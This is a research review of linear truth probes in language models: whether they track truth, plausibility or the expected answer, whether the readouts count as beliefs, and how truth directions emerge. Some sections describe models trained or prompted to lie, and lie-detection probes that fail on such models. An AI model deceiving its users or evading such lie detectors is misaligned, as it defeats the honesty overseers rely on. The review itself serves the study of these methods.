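- 277 common misconceptions, such as "Frogs are reptiles".

A model that has learned from the examples to judge whether claims are true should answer "True" to the first claim and "False" to the second. A model that has learned to judge whether they are plausible should do the opposite. The researchers compared the probabilities of the two answers in many saved versions of OLMo3 and Apertus from different points in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text.

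The models' accuracy rose and fell abruptly, sometimes between neighbouring saved versions, rather than shifting steadily as the models moved from plausibility to truth. Their scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable. Wen and colleagues call this *mode-hopping* and also found it on several other tests. In one, the answers to the example sums were 1, 2, 3 and so on, which can lead a model to continue the sequence instead of doing the next sum. OLMo3-32B's accuracy fell from 81% to 0% and returned to 81.7% within about 40 billion of the trillions of tokens it trained on.

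The experiment measures the model's answers, not its activations, so it doesn't show that a truth direction appears and disappears. A model could represent both properties throughout training while only the property its answers depend on changes. Its overall tendency to answer "True" might also change during training. A stronger tendency would raise its score on surprising truths and lower its score on misconceptions.

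Obvious statements make poor training data for probes, because their labels could mean either "true" or "sounds true". It would be informative to fit a truth probe to each saved version of the model and test it on the surprising truths and misconceptions. If the probe's accuracy rose and fell with the model's, the probe would probably be tracking the same thing as the model's answers.

### The model's own answer

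Models often answer factual questions correctly, so a probe that detects the answer a model is about to give will also look like a truth probe. Such a probe would provide no more information than the answer itself. To claim that a model "knows more than it says", researchers have to show that a probe is more accurate than the model's output, and the result depends on how they measure that output.

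Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, argue that models contain more information than their outputs show. They used 50 multiple-choice questions to compute a difference-in-means direction from wrong answers to correct ones. For each new question, they appended each candidate answer in turn and chose the one whose activation scored highest along this direction. This method was 66.5% accurate with Gemma-2-2B on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, compared with 44.4% for choosing the answer with the highest average log-probability per token.

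This baseline probably understates what the model can express. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) distinguishes two ways to score multiple-choice questions. In *cloze* scoring, which Armstrong and colleagues used, the options never appear together in the prompt, and each is scored by its own probability, so a correct answer can lose because its wording is unusual. In *lettered* scoring, the prompt lists the options as A, B and so on, and the model's answer is the letter with the highest probability. The direction's gain of 22 percentage points over cloze scoring therefore doesn't show that it would beat the model's lettered answers.

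The largest gains were on TruthfulQA, but they depended on which data the direction was fitted on. A direction fitted on TruthfulQA itself beat the cloze baseline by 38 to 52 percentage points, while one fitted on the science questions beat it by only 5 to 13. The TruthfulQA direction may reflect something specific to that dataset, perhaps that its correct answers tend to be more cautious. Training a text-only classifier on the same 50 questions would test this.

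#### A misplaced threshold

Researchers should take a probe's reading and the model's answer from the same prompt to compare them fairly, as Villuri and colleagues did in their logic task. Their results look like a clear case of hidden knowledge. Qwen3-0.6B answered "YES" to all 1,200 questions, so its accuracy was exactly 50%, while a probe tested on new logical structures had an AUROC of 0.964.

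But the output contained most of the same information. Villuri and colleagues subtracted the model's *logit* for "NO" from its logit for "YES", where logits are the scores that the model converts into next-token probabilities. This margin separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.887, but it was always positive. If valid conclusions had margins around 5 and invalid ones around 4, for example, the model would answer "YES" to both, although a threshold of 4.5 would separate them.

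Fitting a new threshold on some logical structures and applying it to others raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Adding four worked examples to the prompt had nearly the same effect, mainly by shifting the margins until about half were negative. The model's errors came more from a misplaced threshold than from a hidden assessment.

The probe still had a small advantage over the margin, with an AUROC 0.076 higher in the 0.6B model, 0.010 higher in the 4B model and 0.008 higher in the 8B model. The 4B model gave 82 wrong answers, and a probe recovered the correct one in 63.4% of these cases, compared with 50% for guessing. The experiment therefore supports a modest version of the claim that models' activations contain information about the correct answer that is missing from their outputs, at least for artificial logic problems in models of this size.

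The output is not always a reliable baseline either. When Villuri and colleagues told the 4B model to answer "B" if the conclusion followed and "A" if it didn't, the margin's AUROC fell to 0.03 for one order of the options. The model had almost perfectly separated valid from invalid conclusions but attached the wrong letters to them.

*Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) measured the overlap between probes and output in 14 models. Controlling for the model's confidence in its output reduced the signal from activation probes by 60.3% on average. The remaining signal could help detect the model's confident errors, but its size depended on the model's architecture and training.

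### The expected answer

Researchers often train truth probes in situations where the model is supposed to be honest and then use them to detect lies. In the training data, the true answer is also the answer the situation calls for, so a probe could learn to track either one. The two answers differ when the model is supposed to lie.

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) studied this ambiguity with a game in which the prompt states a secret value, 0 or 1, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. The model should tell an ally the truth and give a rival the opposite value.

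| User | Secret value | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

The model answers with one of two letters, and the prompt changes their meaning at random in each round. This prevents a probe from succeeding just by detecting which letter comes next.

#### Why the two scores add up to one

For allies, the secret value and the prescribed answer are always the same. If a researcher uses only ally rounds to train one probe to detect the truth and another to detect the prescribed answer, the training data are identical, and so are the resulting probes. Jayabahu calls this *perfect aliasing*. However accurate the probe is, testing it on more ally rounds can't show whether it detects the truth or the prescribed answer.

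For rivals, the labels are opposites. Let s₁ be the probe's score for a random rival round with a secret value of 1, and s₀ its score for a random one with a secret value of 0. Counting ties as half, the probe's AUROC for truth is

P(s₁ > s₀) + ½P(s₁ = s₀).

The prescribed answer is 1 when the secret value is 0, so the two groups trade places. The AUROC for the prescribed answer is

P(s₀ > s₁) + ½P(s₀ = s₁).

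On lies, the probe's AUROC for truth and its AUROC for the prescribed answer add up to 1, because one of the two scores being compared must be higher or they must be equal. If the probe has an AUROC of 0.1 for truth, it has an AUROC of 0.9 for the prescribed answer. We then have no more reason to call it a truth probe that fails on lies than to call it a prescribed-answer probe that works.

The argument shows that ally rounds cannot reveal which property a probe tracks, and that an AUROC below 0.5 on lies is not evidence that the model has stopped representing the truth. It does not determine which property a given probe tracks.

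#### Training on both kinds of round

Including rival rounds in the training data separates the two labels. Jayabahu first trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards for deceiving rivals, until it lied to them in every test round. Across three training runs, a last-layer truth probe trained on ally rounds had an average AUROC of 0.006 on rival rounds. A probe trained on both kinds of round scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the secret value was still perfectly decodable, even though the first probe made it look as if the model represented the opposite.

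The second probe has to rank the secret values correctly for allies too, so it is not just a reversed copy of the first. In four of the reward-trained models, the two probes' directions had cosine similarities of 0.53 to 0.59. The second probe also cannot work by combining the user's role with the prescribed answer, because no weighted sum of the two gives the right value in all four rows of the table.

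Jayabahu compares the prescribed answer to Bürger and colleagues' polarity-sensitive direction. A probe trained only on ally rounds may mix the secret value with the prescribed answer, which reverses for rivals. As with negation, the mix varies by layer. The ally-trained probes that failed at the last layer were perfect at some earlier layers, perhaps because the model had not yet computed its reply.

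Some ally-trained probes did not reverse. A Llama and a Mistral model learned to give rivals the same value whatever the secret was, and their ally-trained probes had AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969 for truth on rival rounds. The Gemma result therefore doesn't mean that every probe trained on honest answers detects the prescribed answer.

#### Refitted and frozen probes

The same ambiguity can make a model's representations seem to change when only the probe has changed. Jayabahu instructed Llama-3.1-8B to deceive rivals, varying the wording of the instructions but not the model's weights, and compared 14 of the wordings using two methods. One method trained a new probe on the ally rounds for each wording. The other trained a single probe with a reference wording and then kept it fixed.

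On rival rounds, the refitted probes had AUROCs for truth between 0.080 and 1.000, which suggests that some wordings reversed the model's representation of truth. The frozen probe scored between 0.875 and 1.000. For one wording, both probes were perfectly accurate on ally rounds, but on the same rival-round activations the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986. Perfect accuracy in honest conditions therefore did not predict how either probe would perform when the model was told to lie.

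A refitted probe sometimes gives a better measurement than a frozen one. In a harder version of the game, the model had to infer the secret value by comparing two quantities. On rival rounds of this version, frozen probes from the original game scored as low as 0.282, while refitted ones reached 1.000. The frozen probes had learned a direction that worked for a stated value but not for an inferred one. When the two methods disagree, reporting both results makes it easier to tell a change in the probe from a change in the model.

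#### How far the result reaches

The evidence comes from one toy game with single-letter answers. Training on both kinds of round also used 700 examples instead of roughly 350, and Jayabahu did not run a comparison with equal amounts of data. The perfect score therefore shows that the secret value could be decoded, but not how much of the improvement came from separating the labels.

A larger problem is that the secret value appears in the prompt. The probe may only be detecting a copy of it, in which case we would learn little about how models represent facts they have to recall or work out. The harder version of the game partly addresses this. In that version, probes trained on both kinds of round stayed at chance up to layer 16 of Gemma-2-9B and reached 1.000 in later layers, whereas a value stated in the prompt was decodable by layer 4. This delay suggests the model computed the value,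 but no model lied reliably in the harder version.

The game also doesn't show that the model uses the direction. In the Gemma model that always lied, adding the direction from the mixed training data to the activations made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. In a Gemma model that followed written instructions to lie, the direction from ally rounds changed the answers more, even though it was the worse truth detector, possibly because it was closer to whatever controls the reply.

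For lie detection, the proposed remedy also has the practical drawback of requiring examples of the model lying, labelled with the truth. Someone monitoring a model that has not yet been caught lying may have none. Researchers can still construct test cases in advance, as *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) does with three datasets. In each, truth is negatively correlated with a rival property: how likely the text is, what the character played by the model believes, or whether the model is following its instructions. A probe that tracks the rival property should rank the statements in that dataset backwards, which reveals the mistake before anyone relies on the probe.

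## When does a truth direction count as a belief?

A probe that tracked truth, rather than wording, plausibility or the expected answer, would show that a model's activations contain information about truth, but not that the model believes what the probe reads out. Levinstein and Herrmann, whose experiments showed that early probes failed on negation, also argue that neither labels nor logical consistency can identify beliefs on their own.

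### Why labels and logic are not enough

Researchers can label a statement true or false only if its truth is beyond dispute. This rules out "We are morally responsible for our choices" and many claims about economics or the future. Among the remaining statements, truth coincides with many other properties, such as "true and commonly believed" or "true or asserted in textbooks". A probe that tracked one of these properties instead of truth would do very well in testing and fail mainly on disputed or unknown questions, where nobody can check it and a working probe would be most valuable.

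Logical consistency doesn't remove these rivals. For any statement x and any property P,

Pr(x is true and has P) + Pr(x is false or lacks P) = 1,

because the second case is the negation of the first. If P is "commonly believed", a probe could obey this rule perfectly without tracking truth alone.

Even a probe that always gives the right answer might not be reading a belief. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine an uncle who is always wrong about whether a share price will rise or fall. His nephew could forecast prices perfectly by reversing the uncle's predictions, but those forecasts would not be the uncle's beliefs, since the uncle trades on his own predictions. Similarly, training adjusts a probe's weights until its output matches the labels, whatever role the information plays in the model.

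A probe's probabilities may also differ from the model's confidence. With CCS, the loss is 0.16 for outputs of 0.6 for a statement and 0.4 for its negation, but 0.0001 for outputs of 0.99 and 0.01. Training therefore pushes the outputs towards 0 and 1 even if the model is only 60% confident. To study confidence directly, Levinstein and Herrmann suggest prompts with known chances. After a description of an urn with six yellow balls and four purple ones, the statement "The ball drawn is purple" should get a probability of 0.4.

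### Four criteria

Herrmann and Levinstein later proposed that a belief-like representation should have four properties: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Each is a matter of degree, and none is sufficient alone.

*Accuracy* means that the readout is mostly right about things the model should know. It is required because true beliefs are supposed to explain why the model performs well. Some philosophers would require only reasonable beliefs, but it is hard to say which falsehoods a model should reasonably believe after training on much of the internet. The basic test is to compare the readout with undisputed facts.

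If the readout is a probability p, the test needs a score that rewards reporting one's actual confidence, such as the Brier score, which gives a penalty of (1 − p)² for true statements and p² for false ones. Someone who is 70% sure of a claim expects a penalty of 0.21 for reporting 0.7 and 0.30 for reporting 1, so the Brier score discourages exaggeration, whereas the CCS loss rewards it.

*Coherence* means that the readouts are consistent with each other. "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author" should not be more probable than either half, and swapping the halves should not change its probability. "The cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same probability as "The dog is to the left of the cup". These tests don't need true/false labels. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but the probabilities of "even" and "odd" should add up to 1.

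*Uniformity* means that the same decoding method works across subjects. A direction that meant "true" for numbers and "false" for cities would fail. The natural test is to fit a probe on some subjects and apply it unchanged to others. Herrmann and Levinstein include this criterion partly for practical reasons, since a scattered representation might track truth but be of little use to anyone trying to read it. A better theory of where models represent truth could therefore reveal uniformity that a single direction misses.

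*Use* means that the model relies on the representation as an agent relies on a belief. Suppose a model has to choose between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple on a rainy day. A researcher could push its representation of "Umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false" and see whether the model then picks the newspaper. This test is more demanding than Marks and Tegmark's interventions, which changed whether a model labelled statements true. Its results are also harder to interpret without knowing the model's goals, because an honest speaker and a liar both benefit from accurate beliefs but say different things.

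### A test of all four

In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested these criteria with linear probes on the residual stream and on single attention heads. Heads work in parallel within an attention step, each moving different information between tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, a head produces 128 numbers per token, compared with 4,096 in the residual stream, so a probe on one head has far fewer numbers to combine into an answer.

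Large models did well on accuracy, and steering them along the probes' directions reliably changed their behaviour, which supports the use criterion. Mendozza and Søgaard found moderate coherence, which they measured with probes calibrated to give meaningful probabilities and by applying probes across datasets. When the training data were diverse, the truth directions were consistent across domains, which supports uniformity. The results for single heads were especially encouraging.

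The uniformity result is the hardest to interpret, because a probe trained on many domains may only add up separate representations. Moderate coherence is a more direct problem for claims about belief, because if the readout changes when a sentence is reworded, it is unclear which readout reflects the model's belief.

Mendozza and Søgaard argue that their results fit some standard accounts of belief, such as *minimal functionalism*. Functionalists define a belief by its causes, its interactions with other states and its effects on behaviour. The minimal version requires only a simple form of this role, so an accurate representation that guides a model's output could qualify. The results would not persuade someone who thinks belief requires consciousness or perception.

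### Reading a belief and changing it

Experiments on whether a model uses a truth direction go back to *inference-time intervention*, which Kenneth Li and colleagues introduced in 2023. They trained a linear probe on each attention head and selected the heads whose probes best distinguished true from false answers. As the model wrote an answer, they repeatedly shifted the outputs of those heads in the "true" direction, which made the answers more truthful without changing the model's weights. They also found that the difference between the mean activations for true and false answers could steer the model better than the probe's weights.

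Sadeghi and Becker found that the difference in means steers truth better than the best probe does. They repeated the comparison across ten layers of three models, for both truthfulness and sentiment. In 59 of 60 cases, the best direction for steering was at least as close to the difference in means as the best direction for probing was. For sentiment, a direction between the best probe and the difference in means at first steered 27% to 56% more strongly than the difference in means. When they used matching texts for probing and steering, this advantage disappeared in two models and shrank in the third.

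A probe's weights serve partly to cancel unrelated variation, so steering with them may have little effect even when the model uses the information the probe reads. A researcher who steers only with those weights may wrongly conclude that the model ignores that information. Steering with the difference in mean activations between true and false statements can mislead in the opposite way. That difference includes every feature that differs on average between the two groups, so a strong effect may come from a feature other than truth.

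Sadeghi and Becker also transferred directions between models, using linear maps fitted on neutral text. Transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the target model's above-chance performance. The transferred difference in means kept 44% to 93% of the steering effect, a smaller share than the probe kept in 11 of 12 comparisons. The directions for reading these concepts therefore seem to be more similar across models than the directions for changing them, although errors in the maps may account for part of the loss.

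### Are trained-in claims coherent?

Researchers can also give a model a new claim and check whether its representations change coherently. Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-32B on four different accounts of why people use AI, with three training runs per account and about 12,000 documents per copy. In one account, most users want to help others, and in another, most want to exploit them. The other two emphasise legitimate self-interest and simply getting a task done.

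They fitted a truth direction on the original model, using statements about cities and Spanish words together with their negations, and scored the claims along it. Because this direction stayed fixed, the higher scores for each copy's own account must come from the models, not from refitting the probe.

Negation helps distinguish a model that has accepted a claim from one that has only become familiar with its wording. If fine-tuning only made certain phrases familiar, "Most users want to exploit others" and "Most users do not want to exploit others" should both score higher, since they share nearly all their words. If the model has accepted the claim, negating it should lower the score. Kumar and colleagues compared the effect of negating a copy's own claims with that of negating the rival ones, and found that the copy's preference for its own account was robust. This supports coherence,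 but only for one logical relation.

The copies' behaviour changed too. Those trained on the exploitative account inferred bad intentions from 78% of harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for the other models. The models still differed in their estimates of users' motives when a system message told them that their training documents were false.

In a trust game, the models' stated expectations could not explain the difference in how much money they sent. The model starts with $10 and can send some or all of it to another player, who receives three times that amount and may return part of it. Kumar and colleagues described the other player as an AI user who had returned money generously in ten earlier games. Models trained on the helpful accounts and models trained on the exploitative accounts both predicted they would get about $15 back if they sent the full $10, but the first group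 sent about $8.60 on average and the second only $3.70. The two groups may have had different goals, or the questions about what to expect and how much to send may have drawn on different assumptions about users.

None of these behavioural results shows that the models act on the information along the truth direction, because fine-tuning also changed many other things. Steering the copies along that direction during the trust game would better test whether they use that information.

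### When the model has no view

People have no view on many questions, but a two-way probe has no output for "no view". It classifies every statement as true or false by comparing one weighted sum with a threshold. A probability of 0.5 could mean that the model represents the chances as even, as with a coin toss, that it has no information about the subject, or that the probe works badly on statements of that kind. Statements about unfamiliar subjects may also score far from 0.5, because the probe's training data had no examples showing where they should fall.

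Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, sort statements into three categories. A statement is true for a model if its probability, given the model's knowledge, is above some threshold. It is false if the probability of its negation is above a second threshold, and neither if both probabilities fall short. With both thresholds at 0.8, "neither" covers statements with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8. This definition still puts the coin toss and the unknown subject in the same category.

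To create statements on which models should have no view, the researchers invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". They then fitted three linear probes, each of which separates one category from the other two, and combined the scores into three probabilities. Their method differs from an ordinary probe in two other ways:

- It reads every token and learns which ones matter. During training, it excludes the part before the statement makes a claim, such as "The city of Riga is in".
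- It uses *conformal prediction*, which turns scores into a set of possible labels that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. A set with two labels means that the probe is uncertain.

The tests covered 16 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and used statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. Ordinary two-way probes often confidently classified the invented statements as true or false, even with conformal prediction added to let them abstain. The three-way method was more accurate and transferred better between subjects.

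Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also found that the "true" and "false" directions were not opposites, and concluded that models represent truth and falsehood asymmetrically. But these directions can fail to be opposites even when truth and falsehood are represented symmetrically. Suppose that true and false statements lie symmetrically at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and invented ones lie at (0, 2). The difference in means between true statements and the other two groups is (1.5, −1), and for false statements it is (−1.5, −1). These directions have a cosine similarity of about −0.38, rather than the −1 of exact opposites, because both point away from the invented statements. The result is better evidence that the models represent something distinctive about the invented statements.

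That feature might be that the names are unfamiliar, not that the model has no view. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that the invented statements need further validation, and suggest using events from after a model's training. A claim that the Milky Way has an even number of stars would also be a good test, because every word is familiar.

Their steering results are also hard to reconcile with Sadeghi and Becker's. They steered models just before the end of a statement and measured how much more this affected the correct ending than a random one. The standardised effect was 0.44 for their "true" direction, 0.41 for Bürger and colleagues' method and only 0.16 for the difference in means, which was among the best directions for truthfulness in Sadeghi and Becker's experiments. One possible reason is that steering just before the ending acts on a statement that has not yet made a claim.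 This comparison also did not match the directions' side effects on neutral text.

If a model represents its own lack of knowledge, it should be able to use this to decline a question. Sadeghi and Becker tested this on 4,000 questions about obscure subjects. They asked each question six times and computed a direction from questions with at least one correct answer to questions with none. Steering along it made the models say "I don't know" more often, but mostly where their wrong answers had varied:

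| Model | Increase on uncertain errors | Increase on confident errors | Random direction, uncertain errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44 points | 5 points | 7 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 30 points | 4 points | 9 points |
| Gemma-3-12B | 18 points | 2 points | 1 point |

Confident errors, where the model gave the same wrong answer in at least four of five samples, resembled false beliefs more than gaps in knowledge. However, the models had already declined to answer 68% to 92% of the questions in the "no correct answer" group, so the direction may represent an upcoming refusal more than a lack of knowledge.

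### The case for and against belief

One argument against attributing beliefs to language models is that they only predict text. Emily Bender and colleagues called them "stochastic parrots", and Murray Shanahan compared them to an encyclopedia, which contains facts without believing them. Levinstein and Herrmann reply that a model may track truth as a means of predicting text, just as an investor who cares only about profit may still need accurate beliefs about companies. Whether tracking truth does help a model is an empirical question, since accurate beliefs are not useful in every environment. The criterion of use also rebuts Shanahan's comparison, because an encyclopedia does nothing with its entries.

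Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Philosophy of AI*, defend the view that models represent the world. They reject three objections: the argument from text prediction, the claim that models cannot understand prompts about an external world, and the claim that memorisation and shallow shortcuts fully explain models' behaviour. Answering these objections shows that models could have beliefs, but not that a particular truth direction is a belief.

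*Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) objects that a representation could meet all four criteria without being a belief. A defence lawyer may treat a client as innocent throughout a trial without believing it. Philosophers call this attitude *acceptance*. Like a belief, it guides action, fits with other assumptions and can occur in many domains. But beliefs respond to evidence and stay fairly stable across contexts, while acceptance depends on practical stakes. After work, the lawyer may stop assuming the client is innocent, even though the evidence hasn't changed.

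A model might also have *fragmented* beliefs, with different ones guiding its behaviour in different contexts. This is one way to read the trust game, in which similar expectations went with very different transfers. Friedman and Duede doubt that probes can distinguish these possibilities and argue that researchers should start by studying behaviour across many contexts.

Their objection is strongest against probes tested in only one context. Researchers could apply a frozen probe to the same claim while varying the evidence and the stakes separately. For example, they could ask about a drug's side effects in a quiz and in a medical emergency, with and without a new clinical trial. If the probe reads belief, its output should change with the trial but not with the emergency. Friedman and Duede call designing suitable data "a research task in itself", but the difficulty seems practical rather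 than fundamental. Herrmann and Levinstein left open whether beliefs must also change sensibly over time.

Current probes perform poorly on models whose beliefs researchers have verified in other ways. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) trained 13 models to say the opposite of what they believed. Cooney used the models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write before answering, to check their hidden beliefs, and confirmed that the beliefs carried over to new tasks. Two kinds of activation probe and a classifier based on output probabilities had worked on models that were only prompted to lie, but they did much worse on the trained models. A judge that read the chain of thought was still 82% accurate, averaged over lies and honest answers. Part of that advantage arose because the selection of models favoured beliefs that were visible in the reasoning. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors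 cannot support confident claims about what models believe.

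## Why would training to predict text produce a truth direction?

Pre-training rewards a model only for predicting the next token. The training text contains falsehoods, which the model also has to predict, and doesn't label which statements are true. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a truth direction might still arise because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. The paper calls this the *truth co-occurrence hypothesis*. For example, the claim that the Earth is flat is more likely to follow if a text has just called the moon landing a hoax. A model that represents the first claim as false can therefore predict the second one better.

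An earlier paper, *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023), suggested that models group writers who share features into "personas", and that some personas are more truthful than others. A model could then use a formal, encyclopedic style as a clue that a text is true. Ravfogel and colleagues remove all such clues and ask whether a truth direction can still arise.

### Do falsehoods cluster?

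Ravfogel and colleagues' evidence from real text comes from *MAVEN-Fact* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2024), a dataset that labels whether events in a text happened. They kept 71,274 event mentions with a definite label, from 2,913 articles, and 2.09% of these mentions were "certain-false". If mentions were independent, the probability that two from the same article were both certain-false would be 0.0209², or about 0.00044. The actual figure was 0.0009, about twice as high.

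This is weak evidence for the hypothesis, because "certain-false" means that the event did not happen according to the text, not that the writer said something false. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a driver "was unable to stop in time". The stop is a certain-false event, but the sentence may be accurate. An article about a concert tour with several cancelled dates would contain a cluster of these events without any false statements.

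Ravfogel and colleagues call the texts news articles, but Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *MAVEN*, took them from the introductions of English Wikipedia pages. This is a further problem because outright falsehoods should be rare there. The hypothesis is still plausible, since some websites are more accurate than others. Measuring the effect would require fact-checking many statements from the same documents.

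### A world of four tokens

To study the hypothesis without the complications of real text, Ravfogel and colleagues created an artificial language in which every text has four tokens:

x y x′ y′

Here x and x′ are subjects, and y and y′ are attributes, as in "France Paris Japan Tokyo". Each subject x has one correct attribute, g(x). With probability ρ, the text is truthful (T = 1) and both attributes are correct. Otherwise (T = 0), both are random draws from the set of attributes A, which might give "France Rome Japan Lima". The correct attribute is the one that follows a subject most often, and texts with T = 1 do not differ in style from texts with T = 0.

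A model that has memorised the correct attributes can use the first pair to predict the last token. Suppose that ρ = 0.8 and there are 20 attributes. A truthful text always has a correct first attribute, while a random one has it by luck one time in 20. By Bayes' rule, a correct first attribute raises the probability that the text is truthful to

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 1/20) = 0.8 / 0.81 ≈ 0.988.

A wrong first attribute reduces the probability that the text is truthful to 0. If the model ignores the first pair, it should give the correct second attribute a probability of 0.81. If it checks whether the first pair is correct, that probability should be about 0.988 after a correct attribute and 0.05 after a wrong one.

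### What the truth bit is worth

Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. We can therefore calculate how much the loss falls when the model's predictions use T.

Assume that there are many attributes, so that a random draw is almost never correct. A model that doesn't use T should give the correct attribute a probability of about ρ and each of the others (1 − ρ)/|A|, where |A| is the number of attributes. Its loss on the last token is

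−ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log[(1 − ρ)/|A|]
= −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ) + (1 − ρ) log |A|.

A model that knows T has no loss on truthful texts, because it can be certain of the answer. On random texts it can only guess, with a loss of log |A|, so its average loss is (1 − ρ) log |A|. The difference between the two models is

H₂(ρ) = −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ).

This is the *binary entropy* of ρ, which measures how uncertain T is before the model reads anything. The gain is 1 bit at ρ = 0.5, 0.72 bits at 0.8 and 0.08 bits at 0.99. At ρ = 1 it is zero, because every text is truthful.

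In the example with 20 attributes, a model gains 0.64 bits from knowing T for certain. If it has to infer T from the first pair, it can gain only 0.57 bits, because a random attribute is occasionally correct.

### How a small transformer checks a pair

The simplest model in the study has one attention layer and no MLP. Its attention gives equal weight to every token so far. A normalisation step then rescales the resulting vector to a fixed length, as in full-sized models. Each subject and attribute has its own coordinate for input and another for output, so it is easy to see what the model has learned. Training adjusts only the matrix that determines what each token contributes to the vector.

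After training on 20 facts with ρ = 0.8, the matrix had a clear pattern. A subject adds its correct attribute and subtracts itself. An attribute does the reverse, adding the subject it belongs to and subtracting itself:

- "France" contributes Paris − France.
- "Paris" contributes France − Paris.
- "Rome" contributes Italy − Rome.

If all of these contributions have size 1, "France Paris" adds up to zero. "France Rome" adds up to Paris − France + Italy − Rome, which has a length of 2 because nothing cancels. The sizes don't have to be equal. If a subject subtracts itself with strength α₁ and adds its attribute with strength β₁, and an attribute adds its subject with strength α₂ and subtracts itself with strength β₂, the squared length is smaller for a correct pair by

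2α₁α₂ + 2β₁β₂.

The model now has a shorter vector for true pairs. A linear probe cannot measure length, but normalisation makes the difference linearly detectable. At the first attribute, the vector also contains one coordinate for the current token and one for its position in the text, both equal to 1. Attention averages the two tokens' contributions, halving their sum. The squared length is then 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 for "France Paris" and 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 for "France Rome".

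Dividing each vector by its length changes the position coordinate from 1 to 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 for the true pair and 1/√3 ≈ 0.58 for the false one. A probe that uses only this coordinate, with a threshold of 0.64, can then separate them. Before normalisation, the coordinate was 1 in every text, so it contained no information about truth.

### Why the model needs normalisation

Ravfogel and colleagues prove that, without normalisation, no linear probe can separate true from false pairs at this position. Four pairs are enough to see why. Before normalisation, each vector is the sum of one part that depends only on the subject and another that depends only on the attribute. Therefore

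v(France, Paris) + v(Italy, Rome) = v(France, Rome) + v(Italy, Paris).

A probe's scores are weighted sums, so they must also satisfy this equation. But if both true pairs scored above the threshold and both false ones below it, the left side would be larger than the right. Normalisation breaks the equation because it divides each vector by a different length. With normalisation, a separating direction exists whenever α₁α₂ + β₁β₂ is not zero, which is the second half of the theorem. In a full-sized model, the MLPs could also break the equation, so the theorem does not show that normalisation is necessary there.

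Another theorem shows how the same pattern improves the model's predictions. After "France Paris Japan", the first pair has cancelled out and Tokyo has the highest score. After "France Rome Japan", the recalled Paris is still present, so Paris and Tokyo tie for the highest score. The vector is also longer, so normalisation shrinks all the scores and makes the prediction less confident.

Normalisation also helps regulate confidence in full-sized models. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) reports neurons in GPT-2 and Llama-2 that act through normalisation to raise or lower the model's confidence, with little direct effect on which token it predicts.

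### Facts first, truth later

In the next experiments, Ravfogel and colleagues trained every part of the model, including the attention and the token vectors. They used 512 subjects, 512 attributes and ρ = 0.99, and regularly fitted new probes on an equal mix of true and false texts.

Within the first 1,000 batches of training, the model memorised the facts and predicted the correct attribute with near certainty, even in false texts. The truth direction appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million texts. At about the same time, the model became less confident in the memorised attribute when the first pair was false.

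This order makes sense because a model can't detect a wrong attribute before it has learned the right one. The delay is probably long because the truth bit improves prediction so little. At ρ = 0.99 it lowers the loss by at most 0.08 bits per text, and the second phase came even later when ρ was higher.

The trained model's mechanism resembled the simple one. Along the main axis of variation, the vector for each subject was roughly the opposite of the vector for its attribute, so correct pairs cancelled. Probes did no better than chance before normalisation but worked after it. Models with more layers could use another mechanism. In four out of five runs, a three-layer model checked the pair at the first attribute and then copied the result to the second subject, where it was needed.

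Ravfogel and colleagues also trained small transformers with MLPs on ordinary sentences from CounterFact. Each text joined two true statements or two false ones about the same kind of fact, such as where people work, and 99% of the texts were again true. The models memorised the facts first, and then a truth direction emerged and their confidence after false statements fell. By the end, a probe on the last layer separated true from false almost perfectly. The effect therefore also occurs with natural wording, but the researchers built the co-occurrence into the data, so this experiment can't show that real text has enough of it to produce a truth direction.

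### Training on true texts alone

A truth direction formed in the simplest model, which has fixed attention, even at ρ = 1, where every training text is true. The model separated true pairs from false ones although its training data contained no false pairs. The hypothesis gives no reason for this result, because knowing T does not improve prediction when every text is true.

Ravfogel and colleagues explain this by analysing the first steps of training. In a version without position coordinates, two steps on predicting y from x, followed by one step on predicting y′ from the whole prefix, are enough to produce the pattern of cancelling contributions, apart from negligible terms. This also holds at ρ = 1. Intuitively, the first pair only interferes when the model predicts y′. Cancelling it shortens the vector, so normalisation raises the score of the right answer, and the ability to detect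 false pairs arises as a by-product.

When the researchers trained the attention as well, a truth direction no longer appeared at ρ = 1. The model learned to attend only to the current subject, which was an easier way to get rid of the first pair but left it unable to compare the first subject with its attribute. A truth direction still emerged at ρ = 0.999, when only one text in a thousand was false. Ravfogel and colleagues can explain why attention narrows when all texts are true, but not why the truth direction survives when a few are false.

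The disagreement suggests that false texts may play a different role from the one the simple theory gives them. The simplest model develops a truth direction without any reward for tracking truth. The more realistic model may need that reward mainly to keep attending to the earlier statement.

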